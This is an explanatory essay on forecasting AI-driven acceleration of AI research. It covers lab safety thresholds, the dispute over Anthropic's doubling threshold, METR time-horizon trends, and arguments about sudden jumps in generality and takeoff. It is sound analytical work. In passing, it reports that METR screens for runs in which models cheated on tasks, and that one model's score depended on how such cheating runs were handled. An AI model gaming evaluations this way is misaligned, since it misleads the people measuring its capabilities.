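Leading AI companies publish policies that link certain capabilities to extra precautions. Anthropic has the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI has the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind has the Frontier Safety Framework. The companies have an interest in where the capability bars are set, since a lower bar could oblige them to act sooner. This section describes the 2025 versions of the OpenAI and Google DeepMind policies, which the companies revise from time to time.

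| Company and version | Threshold for AI research | Kind of bar |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Progress is twice as fast as its best sustained pace before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI | Effect |
| OpenAI, April 2025, "High" | As useful as giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Effect, stated through parity |
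| OpenAI, April 2025, "Critical" | A superhuman research scientist, or a new generation of model in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Parity or effect |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, acceleration | AI has made AI progress substantially faster than historical rates | Effect |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025, automation | AI can fully automate the work of any Google team focused on improving AI, at about the same cost | Parity with a team |

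All three companies use effect bars, but the required effects differ widely. If AI exactly doubled a company's pace of progress from the 2024 level, that would meet Anthropic's threshold, provided 2024 is also the right baseline there. It would probably count as "substantially" faster for Google DeepMind, which gives no number, but it would fall well short of the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's Critical threshold.

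The companies also attach different consequences to their thresholds. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model that reached High needed stronger security, and one that reached Critical required the company to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Google DeepMind's thresholds called for better protection of a model's weights, the trained numbers that someone could steal and use to run it. Anthropic's threshold works more as a warning. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz judged that the most important commitments in that version were to publish a safety roadmap, to report regularly on risk, and to let senior executives, the board and the trust that helps govern the company veto big capability advances. Mowshowitz called the policy "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

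Anthropic changed the wording of its threshold twice in 2026. In April, it published a clearer definition of what it meant by AI doubling the rate of progress, which it called a minor change. It revised the threshold again before its August risk report. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, summarises the July version in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026). For the threshold to be met, Anthropic must observe or expect overall capabilities to be improving twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI R&D. The increase must also plausibly be due to AI automating that work, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

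Doubling the pace of progress is much harder than doubling each researcher's output. Cotra notes that capability depends on training compute as well as software, so if software alone drives the doubling, it has to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps two to three times. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter about equally, labour has to speed up by the square of the software gain, or roughly four to nine times. A company whose researchers each work three times as fast could therefore still be well below Anthropic's threshold.

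### The dispute over Anthropic's doubling threshold

In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that the risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. METR (2026) agreed with that conclusion in May but found the report's evidence inadequate. Part of that evidence came from a staff survey that was too small and had overly coarse answer options, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also thought the argument overlooked that AI could greatly accelerate research before it could fully automate it.

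This last objection is a good reason for an effect bar. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, the model solved some that no public model had solved before. METR still judged that it probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. On an open-ended research task, it chose poor measures of success and prioritized the wrong information. Mythos 5 would have fallen below a bar that required full automation, however much it was speeding up the people who used it.

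Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, covered Mythos 5 and a stronger system called Model 2. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), Anthropic did not plan to release Model 2 and saw signs that AI's ability to carry out research was accelerating. The public report put the effect below the threshold, stating that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". SiliconANGLE reported that Anthropic was less confident of this than before.

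METR also read a private version of the report, and *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the two versions differed. Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was a factor of just under two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated that the private figures for one indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

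METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models Anthropic had on July 15 were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. The findings are compatible because a company can cross an early warning threshold while the danger is still some way off.

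The disagreement over the number was small. A speed-up of 1.97 is 1.5 percent short of 2, and nobody can measure the pace of AI research nearly that precisely. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put the later pace at about double, with a wide margin of error. Anthropic's public statement reported an estimate very close to the bar only as "not yet", so readers could not tell whether it was 1.97 or 1.3. A central estimate with a range would have been much more useful to them than a pass or fail.

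Estimates from the following months were also near the bar but did not settle the question. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) lists a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the document Anthropic published with Claude Opus 5.5, and about 1.7 from a later document for a Haiku model. Adding recent unreleased models to the trend raised the figure to about 1.9. The result therefore depended partly on which models were included, and outsiders could see only some of them.

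The baseline can change the answer just as easily. Suppose a company's models gained an average of 12 points a year before AI began to help, and 15 points a year during their best sustained stretch, and they now gain 27. That is 2.25 times the average but only 1.8 times the best stretch. Anthropic's policy uses the best stretch, which makes the threshold harder to pass, but someone still has to decide how long a stretch counts as sustained and when AI started contributing much.

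Timing is also a problem, because an evaluator can test a single model against a parity bar on the day it is ready but can detect a change in pace only over several models. METR published its view of the July models sixteen weeks after the date in question. At double speed, a company makes as much progress in sixteen weeks as it used to make in thirty-two. Anthropic's wording partly allows for this delay, because an expected doubling counts as well as an observed one, but expectations are even easier to dispute.

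Whether an effect bar is met also depends as much on the company as on the model. The same AI might double the pace of research at a company with plenty of computing power for experiments and barely change it at one where researchers spend most of their time waiting for results. A company can also drop back below the bar. Cotra points out that faster research uses up the easy improvements sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing to maintain the new pace. If the boost stopped growing, progress would slow again even if the AI was as good as ever. By contrast, an AI that has matched the best human researcher will continue to match that researcher's present level.

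By early November, Anthropic had changed its language, writing in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra, who did not work on METR's investigation, concluded from its public findings that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Outsiders can't easily check either statement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder responsible for the scaling policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but argued that the details could show other companies how to go faster.

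## Measuring progress towards a narrow bar by task length

A company cannot easily tell whether it has an Automated Coder (AC), and a change in the pace of research becomes visible only over several models. Forecasters want something they can measure on each new model and plot against its release date. Many use METR's time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, the AI Futures Project has called METR's test "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

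The hours in a time horizon measure how difficult a task is, not how long the AI works on it. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish a two-hour task in twenty minutes. The task also has to be one connected piece of work. A thousand one-hour maths problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each do one.

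### Timing people and testing models

METR starts by timing how long people take to complete tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking which of four files is most likely to contain a password, take people a few seconds. One 56-minute task is to write a program that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules from examples. An eight-hour task is to make a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster.

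METR hires professionals with about five years of relevant experience on average, generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI, and asks them to finish as quickly as they can. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so a task completed once in two hours and once in eight counts as a four-hour task. When METR has no reliable timings, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone took while checking that the task worked.

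METR then gives the model software for using tools and runs it six times on each task. A program scores the results, and reviewers look for runs in which the model cheated. Finally, METR fits a curve that predicts the chance of success from the task's length:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ H − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time the task takes people, H is the 50% horizon, and β is the slope, the amount by which the log-odds of success fall each time the task length doubles. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the ratio of the chance of success to the chance of failure. The formula resembles the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), but it uses human working time instead of a difficulty estimated from the models' scores.

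When t equals H, the exponent is zero and the chance of success is 50%. An 80% chance means odds of four to one, or log-odds of about 1.39. For a model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours and a slope of 0.6, gaining 1.39 in log-odds requires halving the task length 1.39 / 0.6 = 2.3 times, to about a fifth of the original. The 80% horizon is therefore about 3.2 hours.

| Task length for people | Predicted success |
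|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 92% |
| 3.2 hours | 80% |
| 16 hours | 50% |
| 64 hours | 23% |

If the slope were 0.4 instead, the same 50% horizon would imply an 80% horizon of about 1.4 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were roughly a fifth as long as 50% horizons, as in the worked example. In February 2026, METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6 were a 50% horizon of 14.5 hours and an 80% horizon of about one hour, a ratio of about 14.

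The 80% figure is less reliable than the 50% one. As METR (2026) acknowledged in January, the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it can't fit the easy and hard tasks separately. If a model gets better at very long tasks, the curve flattens, and the calculated 80% horizon can fall even though the model is no worse at any task.

A model's success rate on individual tasks at its 50% horizon can also be far from 50%. METR reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of a little over two hours, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Running the model again would help only with that last group.

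### The trend from 2025 to late 2026

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues estimated that the longest time horizon of any AI model had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and they saw signs of faster growth in 2024. If the seven-month trend continued, AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between late 2028 and early 2031.

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* updated the test in January 2026. The new version had 228 tasks, including 31 that take people eight hours or more, up from 14. METR replaced it with a harder set of tasks in November.

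| Date | Leading model | 50% horizon (95% interval) | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | About 50 minutes (28 to 94) | 7 months since 2019 |
| January 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours (2.8 to 12.2) | 196 days since 2019, 131 since 2023, 89 since 2024 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours (5.3 to 66) | |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours | 3.6 months |

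Doubling every seven months multiplies the horizon by a little over three each year, while doubling every 3.6 months multiplies it by about ten.

Some of the apparent speed-up in January came from the choice of tasks. When METR re-tested older models, its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent and its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent. Lower estimates for early models and higher ones for later models made the trend line since 2023 steeper, shortening its doubling time from 165 days to 131. METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different range of difficulty.

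### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added more open-ended tasks, as well as tasks that take people far longer than the earlier ones. On long tasks with checkable answers, the best public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) describes this as about a working week, but 27 hours is only about three and a half eight-hour days.

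A doubling time of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which is between January's estimates of 131 and 89 days. The fast growth of the previous two years had therefore continued, but the update is not evidence that it had sped up.

Horizons from the old and new tasks are hard to compare. The estimates rose from 12 hours in February to 27 in November, only slightly more than one doubling in nine months, while the new trend implies two and a half. Either the February figure was too high, which its wide interval easily allows, or the new tasks are harder than old tasks of the same length.

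Kinniment and colleagues also compared models directly with skilled people. The models usually matched or beat the people on coding and optimisation tasks, where the aim is to make a program as fast or effective as possible.

Models did worse on tasks that required judgement. In one task, they designed new AI evaluations and METR's researchers scored them. METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended work and welcomed the attempt to measure it.

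Reinforcement learning probably explains part of the difference. This trial-and-error training is behind many of the gains in coding and maths, but it works less well when success is hard to define or takes months to confirm.

The results suggest that AC is closer than the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). AC requires writing code well enough to replace a programming staff, which is mostly the kind of work on which models now rival experts. Designing a useful evaluation requires deciding what is worth finding out, which is part of the research taste that SAR requires. But the models were also improving on hard-to-score tasks, and a count of zero useful designs doesn't measure how close the best design came to being useful.

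### How reliable the horizons are

The evidence is weakest for the longest tasks. People had completed timed runs for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in version 1.1, so the lengths of the other 26 were estimates. New timings are expensive. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026) calculates that paying one programmer METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour for a 160-hour task would cost $8,000, assuming someone with a job would agree to do it.

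METR can estimate a model's horizon precisely only if the model fails many tasks. Cotra (2026) reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing one task could have changed Opus 4.6's estimated horizon from 14.5 hours to about 8 or 20. By May 2026, METR warned that any estimate above 16 hours on version 1.1 was unreliable, which is why it needed the new tasks.

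Analytical choices also matter more as models approach the limit of a test. In March, METR (2026) corrected a statistical mistake that had raised recent models' 50% horizons by up to a quarter and had a smaller effect on older models. In June, GPT-5.6 Sol's result depended heavily on how METR treated runs in which the model cheated (METR, 2026).

Another difficulty is that people differ greatly in speed. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, who took 5 to 18 times as long as the software's maintainers. METR's horizons therefore describe what a newcomer to a project could do in the stated time. Someone who already knew the project might need a small fraction of that time.

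ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much such problems matter. METR's calculation treats the average time of successful human attempts as the exact length of a task. The reanalysis instead allowed for the small number of attempts, guessed lengths and failed attempts. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

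The horizons were much less stable. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14 percent. Including failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, because someone who gives up after ten hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. A consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3.

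Such errors need not change the trend. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, every horizon is too, and the number of doublings between two models stays the same. On the November trend, an error by a factor of 2.3 changes the date at which AI reaches a given horizon by only about four months.

An error that grows with task length would distort the measured rate of progress more. If METR assigned stronger people to harder tasks, the long tasks would look too short, but ErnestScribbler could not test whether it had. Suppose the listed times are right for one-hour tasks, but tasks listed at 16 hours would take equally skilled people 32 hours. A rise from one hour to 16 would look like four doublings but actually be five, so the true doubling time would be 20 percent shorter. If the people who estimated the lengths of the longest tasks tended to guess too high, progress would instead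 be slower than it looks.

Increasing the horizon by a given factor is not equally hard at every length, either. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the difficulty of the 228 tasks from the results of 26 AIs. Difficulty barely changed with task length between 2 and 30 minutes but rose steadily outside that range. A model could therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 with much less improvement than it would need to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains.

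### Why no agreed horizon corresponds to AC

To forecast a date for AC from the trend, a forecaster has to decide what horizon an AC would have. On the November trend, a horizon of 80 hours is less than six months away and one of 2,000 hours, a working year, is nearly two years away, so this choice affects the date far more than most of the measurement errors do.

AC depends on whether a company could produce more software with only its AI than with only its programmers, whereas a time horizon is measured on separate tasks with clear instructions and automatic scoring. Programmers at an AI company already know the code, work out what colleagues want and notice when a request makes no sense. METR says that an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced employee's ordinary work.

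Data from real use shows how large the difference may be. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons that OpenAI and Google measured on their own internal work with estimates made by converting ECI scores into METR horizons. At 80 percent success, the converted figures were 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's for the same models. For the best model available on 1 September, the conversion gave 26.7 hours, 133 times OpenAI's figure of about 12 minutes.

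The conversion probably exaggerates the gap. METR's November test put the 50% time horizon of the best public models at about 27 hours. With the usual fivefold ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons, their 80% horizon would be a little over five hours, still about 27 times OpenAI's figure. Some of the remaining gap may come from requests that nobody could have fulfilled, whereas METR checked that a person could complete every task in its original set.

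The required success rate is also unclear. A rate of 50 percent might be good enough if tests catch a bad program at once, because a company can discard it and try again. Even 80 percent might be too low if a mistake could go unnoticed for weeks and ruin an expensive experiment. METR does not report a 99 percent horizon, because measuring one accurately would take many more very short tasks.

Long projects may be collections of shorter tasks. Cotra points out that nobody could usefully divide the job of fixing one small bug among several people, but that teams routinely divide a month-long project into parts. If nearly all large projects can be divided this way, AIs that reliably complete 80-hour tasks could work on software of any size, with some of them managing the others. Cotra thinks this probably won't work fully, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it.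 Dividing up a six-month project well enough could itself be a two-month task.

*METR Time Horizons*, a post from early 2026, suggests that a horizon of about six months, or 1,000 working hours, would probably let AI companies do research twice as fast. METR's estimate of Anthropic's speed-up in October 2026 was already about twofold, when the best public models had horizons of around 27 hours. Anthropic has stronger unreleased models, but they would need a horizon 37 times as long as that of the best public models to match the post's guess. METR has said that estimating a speed-up from a horizon requires much richer data, such as recordings of people working with AI.

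### Why the horizon might grow faster than exponentially

In exponential growth, every doubling takes the same time. Some forecasters expect each doubling to take less time than the one before, which would make the exact horizon required for AC matter less. The table starts from 27 hours and gives the months needed to reach longer horizons, first if every doubling takes 3.6 months and then if each takes 10 percent less time than the last.

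| Horizon | Steady doubling | Each doubling 10% faster |
|---|---|---|
| 80 hours | 5.6 months | 5.5 months |
| 1 working month (167 hours) | 9.5 months | 8.7 months |
| 1 working year (2,000 hours) | 22 months | 17 months |
| 10 working years (20,000 hours) | 34 months | 23 months |

In the right-hand column, no horizon is ever more than 36 months away, however long it is.

Cotra's point about dividing up projects is one reason to expect this pattern. Going from one-hour to two-hour tasks may require new skills, while going from one-year to two-year tasks may require little more than better record-keeping. The pattern could also arise because better AI speeds up AI research, which then improves AI faster.

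Like AI systems, people fail more often at long tasks. In Kwa and colleagues' data, only 286 of 558 timed attempts on the longer sets of tasks succeeded. *Claude now has a horizon of 444 billion minutes(!)* therefore proposes defining the horizon as the task length at which AI's success rate falls to the human rate, instead of to a fixed 50 percent.

Suppose an AI's log-odds of success are 1 higher than people's on one-hour tasks, and fall by 0.6 each time task length doubles, while people's fall by 0.4. The AI's lead shrinks by 0.2 per doubling and disappears after five doublings, at 32 hours. If a later model's log-odds fall by only 0.5 per doubling, its lead lasts for ten doublings, or until 1,024 hours. A model whose log-odds fall by 0.4, as people's do, never loses its lead, so its horizon is infinite. Steady improvement in how well AI handles longer tasks can therefore make the horizon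 rise sharply.

Using this approach, the post estimated that AI would reach human level on METR's software tasks in early 2026, or late 2026 if compared with more capable people. The post was mainly a warning that fixed success rates may understate progress towards human level. Its estimate depends heavily on how well the humans performed. METR later found that models usually match or beat skilled people at coding and optimisation, which fits the estimate fairly well.

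The data so far do not settle how task length will grow. METR found that an exponential curve fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic one, which would reach infinity at a definite date. However, *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* reports that four plausible curves fit the version 1.1 data equally well but give very different forecasts.

Some forecasts have predicted growth that was too fast, and others growth that was too slow. *AI 2027* included a faster-than-exponential curve that reached an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, noted in August that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and METR's first estimate for Opus 4.6 the following February was only about an hour. *METR Time Horizons* predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning used a large share of computing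 power and became harder to expand, but METR had found no slowdown by November.

In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours for the end of 2026. After Opus 4.6's result, Cotra called this much too conservative and guessed over 100 hours. METR's November figure of 27 hours was much closer to the January forecast, though it came from different tasks.

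## How a gain in generality could cause a sudden jump

Time horizons have risen along a fairly smooth curve since 2019, and many forecasts assume this will continue. Some researchers instead expect a sudden jump. They think general intelligence has a natural threshold, and that an AI that crosses it will gain a great many abilities at once. By contrast, people set the general bars described earlier wherever they find them useful, so a system can pass one by raising its weakest score from 49 to 50 without changing much else.

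### The comparison with other apes

The best-known argument for a natural threshold is based on human evolution. Humans and chimpanzees have similar brains, but humans have built nuclear plants and gone to the moon, while chimpanzees have done nothing comparable. The conclusion is that a small improvement in the design of a mind can enormously increase what it can do, so AI developers might come across one too.

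Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make this case in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They say the main anatomical difference is that human brains are three or four times larger, and that our ancestors' brains grew only gradually. In a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano 2021), Yudkowsky adds that natural selection shaped human brains for things like making hand axes and outwitting other humans, yet the same brains could later do nuclear physics. Evolution doesn't add many genes at a time, so some modest change must be able to extend a mind's abilities to many new fields.

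AI Impacts replies that evolution selected for short-term survival and social success, and that early humans may not have been much better at those than their relatives. Developers, by contrast, work directly on the abilities they want. A commenter on Richard Ngo's post *continuing the takeoffs debate* explains the difference with an example. Someone who has studied physics for years may pick up abstract algebra very quickly once their research requires it. A record of their algebra alone would show a sudden leap, even though they had been learning physics steadily.

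Yudkowsky accepts that progress might look different when people are trying to build general intelligence, but says there is still a small, powerful design change to find.

Ngo tested the reply by asking why other animals have so little culture, meaning knowledge that individuals learn from one another. One possible explanation is that culture isn't much use until a species can copy skills accurately. If each learner in a chain copies a skill correctly 90 percent of the time, the first mistake comes on the tenth attempt on average, compared with the 20th if accuracy is 95 percent. A small improvement in copying could therefore make culture much more valuable, even if evolution was selecting for culture directly. Ngo gave this a 40 percent chance of being the main explanation. He gave a 45 percent chance to the explanation that best fits AI Impacts' reply, which is that there was little selection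 for culture because it takes several individuals to benefit from it.

Ngo also gave a 30 percent chance that developers would keep pursuing every simple and powerful improvement to their systems. He gave a 50 percent chance that human progress would have been less abrupt if evolution had been selecting for culture. If the two claims are independent, the chance that both are true is 15 percent. Even so, Ngo moved only slightly towards expecting a fast takeoff, because so many steps separated these questions from the original one.

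If culture caused the human jump, AI may not have a similar one ahead of it, because language models already learn from much of what people have written. Size alone is not a convincing cause either. Yudkowsky and Soares note that OpenAI's GPT-2 had 1.5 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model, and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, four years later, is 1.8 trillion. The models became far more capable over those five fourfold increases, but no single increase clearly resembled the change from chimpanzee to human. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) attributed most of the difference between modern humans and the much earlier *Australopithecus* to better algorithms. The ape comparison is therefore most persuasive if AI still lacks some important algorithm.

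### One algorithm, or one missing piece

If intelligence depends on a single, fairly simple algorithm that nobody has found, whoever found it would make a great deal of progress in one step.

Steven Byrnes (2025) argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that there is such an algorithm and that language models don't have it. The cortex, the outer part of the brain, has about 100 million repeating units, and Byrnes thinks they all run more or less the same learning algorithm. The whole brain's design also has to fit into a fairly small genome. Yet that one design has enabled people to invent farming and science and run billion-dollar companies.

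Byrnes thinks developers have been making up for the missing algorithm with huge amounts of computing power and engineering. An AI with that algorithm might need only one gaming graphics card, even for training. Getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence might take 30 person-years of work or less, whereas Byrnes estimates that it takes millions in the *AI 2027* scenario.

AI Impacts answers that large jumps are rare even though people have invented many simple things, so simplicity can't often be enough to cause one. Deep learning, the method behind today's AI, may also already be the algorithm. Most of the remaining work would then be adding hardware and making adjustments, which usually brings steady progress. A commenter on Byrnes's essay cites Beren Millidge's view that machine-learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex".

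Someone might be expected to have found such a valuable algorithm already. Byrnes concedes that long-overlooked breakthroughs are rare, but gives wheeled suitcases and Bitcoin as examples. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, which no one had proved despite a million-dollar prize, even though the proof might turn out to be simple. Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that Levent Alpöge released a proof in November 2026, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude.

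That result makes another of Byrnes's predictions less likely. He expected language models to help in the search for a new kind of AI, much as existing software libraries do, but not to find it themselves. Models that can help solve problems this hard might well find a better learning algorithm. Skill at research would then come before the jump in generality and cause it.

A jump could also come from adding one ability to a system that already has the others. Suppose a job needs six abilities, each scored from 0 to 1, and output is the product of the scores. A system with five scores of 0.9 and one of 0.1 has an output of 0.06. Raising the weak score to 0.9 multiplies the output by nine.

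Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the missing ability might be long-term memory or continual learning (continuing to learn after training). Similarly, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel argues in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* that every job requires judgement and knowledge that people pick up at work, so developers can't automate a job by building in a fixed set of skills. He also expects that AIs able to learn like people could merge what their many copies learn.

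This argument predicts a jump only if the missing ability arrives all at once. If the weak score rises from 0.1 to 0.2 and then 0.3 over several years, output rises gradually too. Memory seems to be arriving gradually, through workarounds such as long inputs and notes. GPT-6 Astra's results on the ARC-AGI-3 games show that a weakness in memory can greatly limit a system, but these games are only one kind of task. Merging the experience of millions of copies could be a bigger step, because people can't do anything like it.

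### Generality as all or nothing

Ruthenis, in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, argues that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it. The argument starts from Turing-completeness. A computer is Turing-complete if it could carry out any possible computation, given enough time and memory. A computer that falls just short can never carry out some of those computations, so a computer is either Turing-complete or not.

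Ruthenis thinks human thought is universal in a similar way. People can form a concept for anything they come across and then reason with it, as when they treat thousands of traders as a single market. Any agent in a world too big for it to model in full would need this ability. Ruthenis concludes that this is a single ability with no partial version, and that a system that gains it will become far more capable than any earlier system.

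On this account, the language models of 2023 only seemed general. If someone tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, even though it has almost certainly never seen the word used as a variable. Ruthenis attributes this to a ready-made procedure for variables, into which the model substitutes the new name. A model with enough such procedures could handle nearly any request without creating a new procedure.

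A commenter, cfoster0, replied that Turing-completeness is an extremely low bar. Some very simple systems meet it, including one that only updates a row of black and white cells by a fixed rule. If the threshold for intelligence is similarly low, neural networks may have crossed it by 1995. Weak and powerful systems would then differ in speed, memory and acquired skill, all of which can improve gradually.

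Ruthenis accepts that general reasoning might start out weak. People with modern brains hunted and gathered for thousands of years before they built civilisations, and an AI might at first use its new ability rarely and badly. This makes the theory hard to test, because Ruthenis also says that nobody could tell a weak general intelligence from a very good imitation by its behaviour. If the ability can start out weak, an all-or-nothing change inside a system also need not cause a jump in what it can do. Ruthenis expects a jump anyway, because models already have so much computing power and knowledge that the new ability could become very strong within a few steps of training.

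In 2023 Ruthenis observed that language models had produced no scientific breakthroughs, and argued that an AI without general intelligence couldn't contribute new results to research. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis predicted that no known way of improving AI would be enough to reach AGI. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is hard to reconcile with these views, because either Claude has general intelligence and reached it without an obvious jump in overall ability, or an AI can do very important new research without general intelligence.

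### Smooth causes and sharp effects

A system's underlying abilities could improve smoothly and still produce a sudden change in what it can do. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a nuclear chain reaction, in which splitting atoms release neutrons that split more atoms. If each neutron produces k new ones on average, one neutron becomes kⁿ neutrons after n generations. The reaction therefore dies out if k is 0.999 and grows exponentially if k is 1.001, the two values Yudkowsky used in the 2021 debate.

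| Generations | Neutrons if k = 0.999 | Neutrons if k = 1.001 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 1.11 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 0.00005 | 22,000 |

A little more uranium can turn a reaction that dies out into one that keeps growing, even though the physics is the same in both cases.

The comparison works only for processes that build on their own results, such as AI that improves AI or skills that make it easier to learn more skills. Better reading comprehension, by contrast, doesn't automatically lead to further gains in reading comprehension.

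Crossing the threshold doesn't guarantee fast growth. When k is 1.001, doubling takes 693 generations. That is very quick in uranium, where a generation lasts a tiny fraction of a second, but if each generation of AI took three months, doubling would take about 173 years. A fast takeoff would need much shorter generations or a k well above 1, and k would have to stay high as the easy improvements ran out.

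A sharp effect can also occur without any feedback. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the example of flights across the Atlantic. Aeroplanes had been getting faster and flying further since 1903, but they couldn't break the record for the fastest crossing until one could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. The first to do so, in 1919, was about four times as fast as the best passenger ships, so sixteen years of gradual improvement changed the record all at once. AI could have a similar effect on a job if employers can't use it at all until it can do every part well enough.

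Grace notes that some jumps like this are predictable. Long-range missiles have to fly extremely fast to cross an ocean, so anyone tracking rocket speeds could have foreseen a leap in how quickly a weapon could reach another continent. But the forecaster has to know where the threshold is. Engineers knew the width of the Atlantic, while Yudkowsky and Soares say nobody knows which changes took human ancestors past their threshold, or how close AI is to a similar one.

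### How rare jumps are in technology

AI Impacts doubts that AI progress will jump, mainly because progress in other technologies seldom does. It investigated 38 likely candidates for such jumps, and only 20 had one equal to more than ten years of earlier progress. Clear jumps of more than a century's progress happened in a given trend only about once every thousand years on average.

Jumps were also less common in measures of what people ultimately wanted from a product than in measures of its features. Of 16 trends in features, such as the size of ships, 13 had a jump of at least ten years. Only two of six trends in how well a product did its job had one, and none of the six had a jump of a century.

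AI Impacts explains how a technology's performance can jump without a similar jump in value for money. Suppose a gun becomes a hundred times more useful once its bullets travel faster than 500 metres per second. Manufacturers will then be willing to spend nearly a hundred times as much to reach that speed. Bullet speed may jump, but buyers will pay much more for the better gun, so their value for money won't rise nearly as much. Nuclear weapons fit this pattern, since explosive power per kilogram jumped but explosive power per dollar did not clearly do so.

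Yudkowsky objected in 2013 to this way of forecasting, because people who rely on past cases choose different cases and get different answers. A more specific problem is that ten years is a very long time in AI. On METR's November trend, two years of progress multiplies the time horizon by about a hundred. A two-year jump would take the best public models from 27 hours to more than a working year at once, yet AI Impacts would not count it because it falls far short of ten years. The rarity of ten-year jumps in ships and bridges is a good reason to doubt predictions like Byrnes's, but we can infer little from it about smaller jumps that could still be very dangerous.

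### What the record of language models shows

Researchers have already argued about sudden jumps in language models. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) described tasks, including some arithmetic, on which small models did no better than chance and larger ones did well. It called these abilities emergent because extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted them.

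Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the scoring method often created the jump. If a model has to get ten digits right to earn a point, its score can jump even though its chance of getting each digit right rises steadily.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 11% |
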